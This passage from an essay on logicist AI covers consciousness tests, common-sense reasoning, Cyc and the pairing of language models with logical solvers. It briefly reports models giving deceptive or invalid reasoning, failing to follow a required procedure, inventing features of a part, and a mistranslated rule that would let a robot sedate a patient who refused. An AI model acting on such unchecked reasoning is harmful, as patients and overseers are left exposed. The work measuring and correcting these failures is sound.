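4. It reasons that a robot that had received the dumbing pill couldn't have spoken. So it announces that it now knows it didn't receive one.

The third step is the important one because, if the robot had learned only that the robot on the left had spoken, it couldn't have answered until it realised that it was the robot on the left. Ismael and Pollock argue in *So You Think You Exist?* that any sophisticated general-purpose agent needs a mental "I" that refers to the thinker without describing it. The experiment shows that a program can use such a symbol to learn something about itself from what it hears.

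It doesn't show that the robot experienced hearing its voice. A phone can detect that it hasn't been muted by playing a tone through its loudspeaker and picking it up with its microphone. The robot's reasoning is far more general, since it takes account of what the experimenter said and what the pills do. But each step concerns what the robot knows, and none depends on what anything sounds like to it.

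Bringsjord and Govindarajulu later proposed a measure called Λ (lambda) for "cognitive consciousness", by which they mean the structure of what an agent perceives, believes, knows, intends and so on. Roughly, an agent scores higher at a given moment the more of these attitudes it has and the more complex they are. For example, believing that Anne believes that Sally believes that the marble is in the basket counts for more than believing that the marble is in the basket. They have applied Λ to an artificial agent that uses the doctrine of double effect.

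This measure could help compare reasoners. A robot that can't represent what a nurse believes can't notice that the nurse is mistaken, and a low score would reveal that limitation. But Bringsjord and Govindarajulu deliberately leave phenomenal consciousness out of the measure. They have also applied it to Auguste Dupin, the detective in Edgar Allan Poe's stories. Dupin reasons brilliantly but, being fictional, has never felt anything, so a high score can't be evidence of experience. A program may also be able to get a high score easily, since the same group has simulated false-belief tasks with beliefs nested to any depth.

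Other tests concern how a machine interacts with people. *Toward psychological benchmarks in the field of human–robot interaction* (Kahn, Ishiguro and colleagues, 2007) considers nine benchmarks for humanlike robots, including autonomy, imitation, privacy, reciprocity, moral accountability and intrinsic moral value. Researchers can observe whether a robot imitates people or returns favours, and whether people treat it as having value in its own right. But people may treat a robot this way even if it feels nothing, or fail to do so even if it suffers.

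The psychologist John Barresi proposed a much more demanding test in 1987. In his Cyberiad test, a society of artificial people has to keep developing its own culture without falling apart, perhaps for several million years. The machines have no human judge to fool and can't rely on human engineers to maintain them. Passing would be impressive evidence of intelligence and independence, but a society of machines without feelings might also pass, and the members of a human society that collapsed after a few centuries would still have been persons.

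Making these tests harder would not fix them either, because each one measures what a machine does or how it processes information, and Pollock and Bringsjord disagree about whether that is enough for experience. Someone who accepts Pollock's third premise will count a broad enough set of passes as proof, while someone who rejects it will raise the same objection to any set of passes as to the computer that complained about being hit.

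### Whether an ethical robot has to be a person

A robot can act on valid proofs about its duties without being conscious. The doctrine of double effect is a harder case because it has conditions about what the agent intends. If Searle is right, the symbols in a robot's memory don't mean anything to it, so it can't literally intend to save the people on the track. But engineers can still use the doctrine to check a robot's actions. In a well-built robot, a formula of the form I(robot, t, φ) makes it look for ways to bring φ about. If φ is someone's death, the robot is dangerous whether or not this counts as an intention.

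A machine that pursues a harmful goal without wanting it can do just as much damage as one that wants it. Searle's 2014 argument that no machine can be malevolent or want anything, because no machine can be conscious, is therefore not very reassuring, even if it is correct.

A robot may not need to have felt pain to treat patients well. It can learn from charts, faces and complaints that a patient is in pain, just as a colour-blind electrician can wire a building safely by reading labels. But human nurses draw on their own memories of being ill, and a robot without such memories would probably miss some kinds of suffering that nobody had described to it, which is a good reason to keep human nurses on the ward.

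If a robot were a person, its designers would have new ethical problems. Govindarajulu and colleagues' revised version of the doctrine allows an agent to sacrifice itself for others, which seems an easy choice when the agent is a machine without feelings, but overseers would have to count the destruction of a person as a death. They would also have to justify choosing the robot's duties for it and switching it off at night.

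Rapaport thinks it would be wrong to harm any machine that we accept as intelligent because it passes the Turing test, even if Bringsjord is right that it isn't a person. On that view, the designers could acquire obligations to the robot without finding out whether it feels anything. A hospital that only wants its patients to get the right medication on time therefore has a good reason not to buy a robot that imitates a person more closely than the job requires.

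## Common sense and the case that logic cannot reach general intelligence

A machine could be generally intelligent without feeling anything, because it would only have to cope with tasks that nobody had prepared it for. René Descartes thought no machine could do this. In a passage from 1637 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he allowed that machines might do some things better than people. But he thought each ability would need its own arrangement of parts, whereas human reason is "a universal instrument". The Encyclopedia's modern example is Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess but would have lost to ordinary children at a new variant of the game.

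McCarthy hoped to get generality by giving one inference program a large stock of everyday facts, from which it could work out how to handle a new game or a missed flight. Critics have attacked nearly every part of this plan, including the facts, the inference and the idea that a machine needs a stored description of the world.

### Skill without rules

Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s on that much human skill doesn't consist of knowing facts or following rules. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart describe how people learn to drive. A novice is taught rules, such as changing to second gear at ten miles an hour. With practice, the learner starts to listen to the engine. An expert just changes gear at the right moment, and usually can't state a rule for when to do it.

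The brothers also asked a chess master, Julio Kaplan, to play at five seconds a move while adding numbers read aloud at about one per second. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. If playing well required deliberate reasoning about each move, the adding should have ruined his game.

The usual reply is that the rules may be unconscious, like the rules of grammar, to which Pollock compared the rules of reasoning. Kaplan's games show that he didn't need to reason consciously, but his brain may still have been following rules. The reply is correct, but it doesn't help a logicist much, because someone still has to discover the unconscious rules and write them down.

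Robotics engineers now avoid writing such rules. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes how they train robots instead. Someone operates a robot by remote control through the same task hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings so that the robot can do the task itself. Robots have learned to insert keys and spread peanut butter this way using only cameras, although the test's designer had expected both tasks to need a sense of force. Dreyfus was therefore right that writing rules is a poor way to produce this kind of skill, but computers can learn it from recordings.

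### How much everyday inference is deduction

Drew McDermott knew logicism from the inside. He had helped to invent nonmonotonic logic before he and Steve Hanks showed that it gave the wrong answer about the loaded gun. In *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987), he set out the logicist position in order to reject it. It goes roughly like this:

1. An intelligent program needs a lot of knowledge.
2. The program must represent this knowledge somehow.
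3. We can and should write the knowledge down before we write the program.
4. The notation needs a semantics, and the only candidate is the logician's account of when formulas are true.
5. That account justifies deduction and no other kind of inference. So deduction had better do much of the program's thinking.

McDermott objected that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". If I find an empty soda cup, I conclude that someone drank the soda. This isn't a deduction, because someone could have poured the soda down the sink. I could make it one by adding a premise that rules out every other explanation, but I have no such premise in mind and wouldn't believe it if I did.

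*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), a short draft in McCarthy's files, gives the best answer to this. According to the draft, the important question is which inferences a machine can *usefully* carry out as deductions, whatever people do. Someone who has never studied geometry can use visual imagination to see that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles, but Euclid showed how to deduce it. Similarly, nobody could deduce what a computer program does until logicians invented a formal semantics for programming languages.

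Nilsson (1987), in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example in which even generalising from a single case becomes a deduction:

1. There is some colour that all emeralds have.
2. Nothing has more than one colour.
3. This emerald is green.
4. So all emeralds are green.

Anyone who already believes the first two lines makes no leap in going from one emerald to all of them, although we usually think of this as a leap. People probably do believe something like those lines about gemstones. They don't believe the same about cars, so nobody concludes from one green car that all cars are green.

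This is a good answer to McDermott's claim about deduction, but it takes a lot of work. Someone has to find the premises that turn a sensible guess about a soda cup into a proof, then do the same for the rest of everyday reasoning. The 1986 draft acknowledges that each new area, from geometry to the behaviour of programs, took many years of "painfully slow progress", and expects everyday physics to be no different.

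Jon Doyle, who had worked with McDermott on nonmonotonic logic, thought both sides had the wrong picture of reasoning. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) points out that reasoning is something an agent does, so it depends on what the agent wants. Logic determines which inferences are valid but not which are worth making. From "The patient is in pain", for example, a program can validly infer "The patient is in pain or the moon is made of cheese" and endless other useless conclusions. Two agents with the same beliefs could be "competent or comatose", depending on which inferences they make.

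Doyle nevertheless thought knowledge was worth writing down before programming, provided the writing covered preferences and plans as well as facts. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, disagreed, based on their experience building expert systems, programs that copy a specialist's judgement in a narrow field. Textbooks leave out much of what experts know because experts find it too obvious to print. The way to find this knowledge is to build a program, let an expert watch it do something stupid, and add whatever was missing.

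Bobrow and Stefik compare McDermott to a child who has stopped believing in Santa Claus but still hopes for a way round the evidence. One of McDermott's examples was working out whether a paper clip could be used as a key chain. That takes knowledge about holes, bending wire and the sizes of keys, and McDermott wanted to state these facts separately in logic and let deduction combine them. Bobrow and Stefik think this was always too much to expect of logic. Logic can show that a line of reasoning is sound, but something else has to find it. A program with a three-dimensional model of the clip and the key could try fitting one through the other.

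### Nilsson and Birnbaum on whether knowledge depends on its use

Nils Nilsson defended the third step of McDermott's list, that knowledge can be written down before the programs that use it. Like McCarthy, he argued that a fact stored as a sentence can serve purposes the designer never planned. By contrast, a robot can use knowledge built into a procedure for choosing drugs only when it is choosing drugs.

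Nilsson also denied that logicists want machines only to deduce. Suppose a robot's sentences imply that a box is blue or green. If the designer has no idea which, the robot should use only sound inference and not conclude that the box is green. If the designer thinks green is more normal, the robot may reasonably jump to that conclusion. Nilsson even expected efficient machines to look most things up in ordinary data structures and use deduction mainly as a "fall-back". This is a sensible design, but in accepting it Nilsson conceded a good deal to McDermott.

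Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, a published response to Nilsson, credits the logicists with showing how much intelligence depends on the content of knowledge, but he denies that anyone can specify that content without considering its use. His best evidence comes from QA3, an early program by Cordell Green that planned by proving theorems. Whether QA3 could solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, or write a program to sort a list, depended on how Green worded the axioms. It could succeed with one set of axioms and fail with a logically equivalent set. So Green had to know what the axioms were for before he could write good ones.

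Birnbaum's other main objection concerns contradictions. On the standard semantics, a set of sentences means whatever is common to all the situations in which they are all true. If two of the sentences conflict, no such situation exists, so a huge knowledge base with one contradiction in it has no more meaning than gibberish. But people plainly have conflicting beliefs and go on thinking. Birnbaum's example is his own views on abortion. He had concluded that a fetus isn't a human being, and then found that he had qualms this conclusion couldn't explain.

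Nilsson allowed machines to hold several conflicting theories, just as physicists treat light sometimes as waves and sometimes as particles. Birnbaum asks whether the machine *believes* these theories. If it does, the standard semantics can't describe its beliefs. If it doesn't, its beliefs play little part in its reasoning. Birnbaum reports that McCarthy proposed adding "unless something is abnormal" to every sentence, combining all the theories and minimising the abnormalities. This would guarantee consistency, but nobody could tell what the combined theory implied, since experts had struggled to work that out for even the four axioms about Fred and the gun.

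Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, considers conflicting proofs the deepest problem for logic. He imagines two computer models of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, one giving a proof that the plant will be safe on 1 July 1987 and the other a proof that it won't. Each proof may be flawless given its own premises, so checking the proofs more carefully doesn't resolve the conflict. People settle such conflicts by debate and negotiation, and Hewitt thinks computers would have to do the same.

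Argument-based reasoners such as OSCAR answer part of this objection. When two of its arguments conflict, OSCAR suspends judgement or follows the stronger one, and keeps its other beliefs. This resolves the worry about gibberish but not the problem with QA3, because OSCAR also has to search for its arguments, and the wording of the premises affects what it finds in the time available.

### Brooks's robots and the world as its own model

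Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought the argument about how to represent knowledge was a distraction. *Intelligence without Representation*, which appeared in the same 1991 volume as Birnbaum's response, proposes building robots from layers that each connect sensors directly to motors. In one robot, the lowest layer kept it from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. No layer maintained a description of the room. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, since a robot can use its sensors to find out where a wall is.

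Another of his group's robots, Herbert, collected soda cans from people's desks. One part of Herbert moved the arm until the fingers were on either side of a can. The hand closed whenever something interrupted a beam of light between the fingers. The hand didn't need a signal that the arm had found a can, and nothing in the robot recorded that there was one.

Brooks supported this approach with an argument from evolution. Life took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, and less than half a billion from insects to people. He inferred that moving and perceiving are the hard part, and that reasoning and language are fairly simple once an organism can move and perceive.

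David Kirsh replied in the same volume, in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?*, that this works only for behaviour that present surroundings can control, which excludes taking precautions against a future danger and predicting what another agent will do. For example, a robot can't find out where Sally will look for her marble by inspecting the world, because the marble is in the box and she will look in the basket. The robot has to store Sally's belief about where the marble is, even though that belief is false.

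Nilsson accepted that slow reasoning can be fatal in an emergency. He described designs in which fast, simple layers take control when slower layers that do more reasoning haven't finished. But he added that networks that don't reason "may sometimes perish in the act". For example, a robot that dodges a falling ladder by reflex could jump into the path of a car.

Recent AI history supports only half of Brooks's evolutionary argument. Anthropic, an AI company, has found that language models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, so movement is hard, as Brooks thought. But these models learned to write essays and computer programs first, without having bodies, which is the opposite of the order he expected.

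### How symbols get their meaning

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, accepted that machines might need symbols but asked how the symbols could mean anything to the machine. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he imagines trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that is entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, so you could keep looking words up forever without learning what any of them mean.

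Nilsson knew that the names of a robot's symbols help only its designer. He proposed adding sentences until the remaining interpretations of the symbols are close enough to the intended one for the machine's purposes.

Adding sentences can't by itself fix what a robot's symbols refer to. Suppose a detective robot has a long list of true sentences about Moe and his knife. Now reinterpret them by swapping the two. "Moe" refers to the knife, "owns" applies to the same pairs of things as before but with Moe and the knife exchanged, and every other symbol changes in the same way. However long the list is, every sentence on it is still true, because the swap preserves the pattern of relations the sentences describe.

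Harnad proposes connecting some symbols to the senses and building the rest out of those. If a machine can pick out horses and stripes with a camera, we can tell it that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and it will recognise the first zebra it sees. Birnbaum similarly suggests that a symbol gets its meaning from the part it plays in thought, perception and action. On his account, "prime number" means less to him than to a number theorist, because he can do less with it.

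This is a good reply on behalf of logic, since a logicist can connect the symbol "horse" to a camera. But the connection requires a program that can recognise horses, and nobody has managed to write a satisfactory definition of how a horse looks, so engineers train a neural network on pictures instead. A logicist robot can therefore have grounded symbols, but it probably has to get them from a part of the machine that doesn't work by logic.

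Learning from text also accomplishes much more than Harnad's dictionary example suggests. A language model trained only on words can generate instructions for saddling a horse and reasons not to stand behind one. Someone who agrees with Harnad can still deny that the model understands this text, just as Searle denies that the man in the Chinese Room understands Chinese. But language models have become broadly competent with words without grounding, so Harnad's problem is a better objection to calling a machine's symbols meaningful than to expecting the machine to be useful.

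### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought that researchers should enter common sense into a computer by hand instead of continuing to argue about it. In 1984 he began the Cyc project at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and a company called Cycorp took it over in the mid-1990s. People would write down, in a formal language, the things that encyclopedia writers assume their readers already know, such as that people stay dead once they have died and that you have to be awake to eat. Lenat expected that by the mid-1990s Cyc would contain enough knowledge to read ordinary text and acquire most of the rest that way.

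One of Lenat's examples was a search for pictures of happy people. Cyc had to find a photograph captioned "A man watching his daughter learn to walk", which shares no important word with the request. The reasoning is roughly:

1. Learning to walk is an achievement for a small child.
2. Parents normally love their children.
3. People are normally happy when someone they love achieves something.
4. So the man in the photograph is probably happy.

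A human picture editor knows all this without being told, but Cyc's staff had to write a formula for each general fact and make sure that it didn't produce nonsense elsewhere. In a story that Lenat liked to tell, Cyc's database included the fact that people have no electrical parts. When given the information that a man called Fred was shaving with an electric razor, it generated a question about whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving.

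Cyc's designers dealt with contradictions much as Hewitt recommended, by dividing the knowledge base into "microtheories" that only have to be consistent internally. One can contain the claim that vampires don't exist while another, for fiction, contains the claim that Dracula is a vampire. The designers also found that a general theorem prover was far too slow. By 2023, according to a paper that Lenat wrote with the psychologist Gary Marcus, Cyc had more than 1,100 reasoning modules, each suited to a certain type of problem. This is close to what Bobrow and Stefik had said would be necessary.

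In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc, his project to write down common sense by hand, would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 it contained about 24.5 million rules and other assertions, and had taken well over a thousand person-years. In a 2025 obituary for the project, Yuxi Liu estimated that it had cost about $200 million in total. That is little by the standards of today's AI companies, but it made Cyc by far the largest attempt of its kind.

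Cyc's results were modest. It did useful work for paying customers. At the Cleveland Clinic, for example, it translated researchers' questions about heart patients into database queries. But it never reached the point where it could learn mostly by reading instead of from what people typed in, the prediction that had justified the project. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos has called it a catastrophic failure. Lenat and Marcus, however, thought Cyc had shown that a machine can reason over a very large body of common sense and explain every step, which they didn't trust language models to do.

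Both verdicts are partly right. Cyc showed that people can write tens of millions of formulas and get a program to use them, which many had doubted. But by the standard Lenat had set, it failed to show that this leads to general intelligence. A defender can always say that Cyc needed a few million more rules, but that reply becomes less convincing each time millions more are added without the expected result.

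Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc, the free version of its knowledge base, in 2017, and Lenat died in 2023. The company has continued to sell systems built on Cyc, with healthcare among its main markets, but no one seems to regard Cyc as the main hope for general intelligence any longer.

### Foos, bazes and humanoid robots

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on AI offers some questions that were beyond Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. One of them supposes that I have 4 foos and 5 bars, and that no foo is a bar. I then get 3 bazes, all of which turn out to be foos, and Watson has to say how many foos I have now. Watson worked largely by retrieving and ranking text, and no text contained the answer. In full, the reasoning is:

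1. I have 4 foos.
2. I get 3 bazes, and each of them is a foo.
3. None of those 3 is among the 4 I already had.
4. Getting them doesn't make me lose any.
5. So I have 7 foos. The bars make no difference.

The question contains only the first two lines. Given all four premises, a theorem prover could do the rest instantly. The difficult part is reading the English and supplying lines 3 and 4, where line 4 is a small frame axiom. Today's language models do this easily, even though "foos" and "bazes" are made-up words.

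Another question is what IBM's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return compared with risk, was over the last 60 days of trading. The answer changes daily, so no model can have memorised it, but a model with access to share prices can calculate it by writing and running a few lines of code. According to the entry, neither Watson nor AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at Go, could read the rules of Go in plain English and write a program to play it, but current models can. The entry's remark that no computer can debate a sharp toddler is also out of date.

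These models are strongest at language, so physical tasks are a harder test of how general they are. Anthropic found that today's best models can't control a humanoid robot unless engineers also give them a controller, a separate program already trained to handle movement. When models supervise a controller, they can find their way around and manipulate objects, and newer models are much better than older ones at adjusting their strategies.

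So these models still depend on another system to move a body. But it is remarkable that programs trained mainly on text can direct a robot, and no one has achieved comparable breadth with a set of axioms.

### Unnecessary, or also insufficient?

These systems show that a machine can be broadly capable without anyone specifying what it knows. That refutes the strong claim that designers have to formalise common sense before a machine can have it, and it undermines Nilsson's best argument. He admitted that "the declarative thesis is still just a thesis", but thought the alternative was a separate hand-built procedure for every niche, which would be far too much work. He didn't foresee one learned network that serves thousands of niches without either sentences or hand-built procedures.

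The success of learned systems doesn't show that explicit specification could never be enough for general intelligence. In a trivial sense, specification must be enough if learned systems are, because an engineer could write each weight of a neural network as a formula, add axioms for arithmetic, and have a theorem prover derive the network's outputs, though very slowly. But this wouldn't vindicate logicism, because logicists wanted knowledge that people could write and read, and none of these formulas would be about things like marbles or medicine.

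The evidence on that narrower question is fairly strong but not conclusive. Cyc had four decades, and language models passed it in breadth within a few years of appearing. The most likely explanation, which Bobrow and Stefik gave in 1987, is that people can't list most of what they know, and each fact they do list needs further knowledge to put it in the right place. This limit on human authors might not apply to formulas that machines write, so it remains open whether a logical knowledge base not written by people could do better.

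*Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), another document in McCarthy's files, states, "We logicists will keep at it," and argues that the only way to beat them is to find something much better that isn't "just logic in disguise". It predicts that anyone who devises a language for expressing and communicating common sense will end up reintroducing most of logic.

The logicists have lost the first part of this bet, but the second part is harder to settle. Nilsson listed what a machine's language must be able to express: that one of two things is true without saying which, that something is false without saying what is true instead, that everything of a certain kind has a property, and that at least one thing has it. He rejected English as too ambiguous for computers, but noted that if it did work, all the knowledge in books would be available at once. This has more or less happened,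 and people now instruct machines in English, which can express everything on Nilsson's list with words like "or", "not", "all" and "some". Machines have therefore regained the expressive power of logic, but without the guarantee that their conclusions follow from what they were told.

### Belle's defence and Bringsjord's separate field

In *On the relevance of logic for AI*, Vaishak Belle answers several mistaken objections to logic that he found on social media. One is that logic deals only with true and false, while learning deals with numbers. But logicians have attached numbers to formulas for decades. In fuzzy logic, for instance, a sentence can be true to degree 0.7, and "A and B" is as true as the less true of its parts.

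Probabilities can also be attached to formulas, and Belle adds a point from McCarthy that favours logic. A doctor may be 90% sure that a patient has one of two infections but have no view about which. The probability of the first infection could then be anywhere from 0 to 90%, and a good formalism shouldn't force the doctor to pick a number.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has objected that logic is hard to reconcile with how networks learn, by making small changes that gradually reduce an error. Belle replies that a logical rule can be part of the error. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.9 that a drug is a penicillin, 0.8 that the patient is allergic to penicillin, and 0.3 that the drug is safe for this patient. These three claims can't all be true. If we treat them as independent, the network's outputs imply a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.22, that they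 are all true. This number changes smoothly with the outputs, so training can push it towards zero.

That answers LeCun's objection as he stated it. Belle is less convincing when he says that supporters of symbolic AI never explicitly claimed that there are symbols in our minds. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon claimed in 1976 that a physical system of symbols is *necessary* for general intelligence, and they included human beings. Some of Belle's evidence is also out of date. He reports that GPT-4, when asked for the name of the daughter of Laura's mother, replied that it had no personal information about specific individuals, but current models answer questions like this correctly.

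Belle's argument about exceptions is stronger. A critic had dismissed nonmonotonic logic as wasted effort, and Belle answers that no other technique has solved the problems it was designed for. Language models do withdraw conclusions when given new information, and they would cope well with the taxi that McCarthy's traveller forgot. But nobody can state the general rule by which they do this, or prove that a model will always withdraw the right conclusion. Belle's defence therefore shows that logic is more flexible than its critics think, but not that a machine needs logic to be generally intelligent, which he mostly doesn't claim.

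Logicists and their critics once argued over what counted as AI. Birnbaum accused Nilsson of defining AI by its use of declarative sentences, so that vision, emotion and the control of movement would count as "very nice computer science" but not as AI. By 2008, when Bringsjord published his manifesto for a separate field, the logicists themselves wanted to leave AI.

The idea of a separate field has some merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on logic-based AI credits formalisation with smaller-scale successes in robot planning, groups of communicating agents and reasoning about how physical devices behave. A separate field could pursue these without being expected to produce general intelligence. It would also suit the work on ethical robots, where the goal is a proof about a limited set of actions and breadth matters less.

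But complete separation would leave logicist AI without enough premises. A proof that a robot may give a patient a drug starts from formulas about who is in the bed and what is in the syringe. Logic can't produce those formulas from a camera image. People must type them in, as Cyc's staff did for forty years, or get them from the kind of system Bringsjord wanted to leave behind.

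## Joining logical reasoners to learned models

In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues relied on people to translate a robot's ethical code into formulas, because machines couldn't work directly with English. Language models now can, and they can draft formulas for a hospital's code in minutes, which would spare logicists most of the typing that Cyc required. But they can also act on the English code directly, so a hospital that trusted them to do so wouldn't need the formulas.

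Bringsjord's group at first saw language models mainly as a source of bad reasoning. In *Identifying & Rectifying Defective and Deceptive "Reasoning" from LLMs*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2023) argued that GPT-4 couldn't reason validly and was therefore a dangerous assistant for intelligence analysts. In their example, the parts of a banned machine enter a region through different ports, in months 4 and 6, and an analyst wants to know whether the machine is there. They proposed that logic-based software correct or reject the model's reasoning while the analyst works. Their general claim about language models is now out of date, but the proposal doesn't depend on it. Even a model that usually reasons well makes some mistakes that a logical check could catch.

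### Translating a rule into logic

Most systems that combine the two work like this:

1. A language model reads the text and writes the facts, the rules and the question as formulas.
2. A conventional program converts the formulas into the input format of a solver, which works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together.
3. The solver tests the question q. If the facts and rules can't all be true together with ¬q, then q follows from them.
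4. If the solver rejects the formulas, or its results make no sense, the model gets an error message and tries again.

Logic guarantees only step 3. Suppose a hospital's code contains the rule "The robot may sedate a patient only if a doctor has approved it", and a doctor has approved sedating Ann. This doesn't settle whether the robot may sedate her, because approval is necessary but may not be enough. She might have refused, for example. But "only if" is easy to misread as "if". With may(x) for "the robot may sedate x", the two readings are:

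```
right:  ∀x (may(x) → approved(x))
wrong:  ∀x (approved(x) → may(x))
```

From the wrong formula, the solver can prove that the robot may sedate Ann:

1. A doctor has approved it: approved(ann).
2. By the rule, approved(ann) → may(ann).
3. So may(ann).

Every step is valid, and no amount of checking the proof will reveal the mistake, because the English sentence isn't one of the premises.

The repair step may not help either. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, had a neat way of deciding when a translation needed repair. They ran the solver twice, once with the question added to the premises and once with its negation. If the two results were the same, the translation had to be wrong, because every question in their experiment was either true or false. Applied to the rule about sedation, their test gives:

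| Translation | Adding may(ann) | Adding ¬may(ann) | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | consistent | consistent | same, so ask for a repair |
| Wrong | consistent | contradiction | different, so accept may(ann) |

The test rejects the right translation and accepts the wrong one. It suited McGinness and Baumgartner's questions, but ethical codes often do not settle a case, so a system that applies them must also be able to answer "not settled".

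Overseers have a better chance of catching the error if they ask the solver about cases where they already know the answer, though somebody still has to think of the right case. For example, with the wrong formula, the solver returns "yes" when asked whether the robot may sedate an approved patient who has refused, and any nurse could see that something had gone wrong.

Models also name things inconsistently. In *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*, Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) found that many translation errors came from failing to define each predicate once and reuse it. Suppose a rule forbids sedating anyone for whom refused(x) is true, but the model translates Ann's medical notes as declined(ann). The solver treats "refused" and "declined" as unrelated, so it can't prove that sedating her is forbidden. A robot that may do whatever it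 can't prove to be forbidden would sedate her.

The choice of logic matters too. In *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025), language models did best on two sets of reasoning problems when they translated them into first-order logic, and worse with answer-set programming, which researchers have used for norms and defaults. Robot ethics needs specialised logics, such as DCEC, with operators for belief, intention and duty. Models have probably seen far less text in these logics than in first-order logic, so they may well make more mistakes when translating into them.

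### Measuring what a solver adds

McGinness and Baumgartner tested leading models from December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025 on PrOntoQA, a program that generates true-or-false reasoning questions. A question might state that every sheep is a reptile and every reptile has wings, and ask whether Dolly the sheep has wings. The premises are deliberately false so that facts about real sheep don't help. The 300 problems took one to three steps of reasoning and included irrelevant statements. The researchers asked each question both on its own and with various instructions on how to reason.

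| Model | Plain question | Best instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, original release (2023) | 48% | 77% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 83% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 93.3% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 94.3% | 97% |
| GPT-o3 (2025) | 96.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 98.7% | 100% |

They then had three small models, with 10 to 14 billion parameters, translate the problems for a solver called Z3. These combinations scored between 98.3% and 100%. McGinness and Baumgartner say they used about a fifth as much computing as DeepSeek R1, but their figures range from about 18% to 36% of what DeepSeek used on a plain question. Translation took almost all of this computing, as Z3 solved each problem in ten milliseconds or less.

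So a solver let a small, cheap model match the best large ones. But McGinness and Baumgartner acknowledge that the problems were very easy for a solver, and PrOntoQA's regular sentences are also much easier to translate than a hospital's code would be.

The study also measured whether the models reasoned in the way they were told to. When GPT-4 was told to work backwards from the question, it got 98.7% of the answers right, but it followed the required order of steps in only 46% of those right answers. The 2025 models did much better on this measure. This matters to a robot's overseers because they may have approved a procedure as well as a result.

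Wang and colleagues compared models with and without a solver on harder problems, giving each model one attempt with no repairs. On three standard benchmarks, the solver changed the average accuracy of four leading models by less than one percentage point, and it slightly lowered the average for two of them. Earlier researchers had reported gains of 5 to 19 points with GPT-4 and GPT-4o on two of the same benchmarks. The leading models had become good enough to solve problems of this length without a solver.

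The solver still helped on longer problems. Wang and colleagues generated problems that took up to 17 steps. On problems with 1 to 5 steps, models did about equally well with and without the solver. The solver gave an advantage of 5 percentage points with 6 to 9 steps and 14 points with 14 to 17 steps. On the longest problems, models with a solver kept 76.7% of the accuracy they had on the shortest ones, while models without it kept 62.2%.

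Both methods got worse as problems grew. Unaided models did so because they made mistakes in reasoning and sometimes contradicted themselves, and models with a solver because they made mistakes in translation, from which the solver then reasoned correctly. When Wang and colleagues prepared the problems, they discarded any for which a language model's answer disagreed with the solver's. This probably removed some of the problems hardest for unaided models, so the solver's real advantage may be larger than the study measured. But the study covered only first-order logic and simple, unambiguous sentences, neither of which is typical of ethics.

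### Correcting an argument about a game

In the systems described so far, the solver does the reasoning. Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi (2024), in *Towards Logically Sound Natural Language Reasoning with Logic-Enhanced Language Model Agents*, instead used a solver to check reasoning that a language model had written in English. Their system, LELMA, uses one model to choose a move in a game and explain why, and another to translate the explanation's claims into queries. For example, "A payoff of 3 is higher than 5" becomes higher(3, 5). The solver tests each query against a logic program that describes the game in McCarthy's situation calculus. If a query fails, the first model receives the correct fact in English and tries again, up to five attempts in all.

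They ran 30 trials of each of three games with GPT-4o and with Gemini 1.0 Pro, both now old models. The share of GPT-4o's answers with no payoff errors rose from 22% to 78%. Gemini's rose only from 19% to 37%, because it often repeated its mistakes or made new ones.

The check also let many errors through. Of GPT-4o's 90 final answers, 86 came before the fifth attempt, which means the solver had found nothing wrong with them, but the human judges found errors in 20 of those 86. This may overstate the problem, because the judges often disagreed and an answer counted as correct only if all three accepted it. Still, a translator can miss a claim or get it wrong, and the solver had no query to detect some of the mistakes, such as miscalculated expected payoffs.

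One of the games was the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. GPT-4o at first cooperated in 97% of trials, often giving reasons that misstated the payoffs. After the solver corrected its facts, it cooperated in 23%. Most of the facts the solver could check concerned the model's own payoff. Better reasoning made the model less cooperative, much as Hitchcock would expect of an agent with only its own likings.

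### A robot that has to fetch a thermostat

*Why Cognitive Robotics Matters* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with a program that reasons over explicit, hand-built knowledge. The robot architecture, HARMONIC, has a slow upper layer that decides what to do and a fast lower layer that controls movement. The upper layer is normally OntoAgent, which stores concepts, their causes and step-by-step procedures in symbolic form, and checks that preconditions hold before each step. The researchers replaced OntoAgent with each of six language models in turn and left the rest of the robot unchanged.

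In the task, a mechanic on a ship reports that an engine is overheating and later asks the robot to fetch a new thermostat. The robot doesn't know what the part looks like, so it should ask before setting off. Each model had five trials with only its own knowledge and five in which it could also look up OntoAgent's procedures, written in English.

| | Models alone | Models with procedures | OntoAgent |
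|---|---|---|---|
| Set off before checking what to look for and where | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Made up features of the part | 100% | 57% | 0% |
| Chose the right kind of search | 57% | 93% | 100% |
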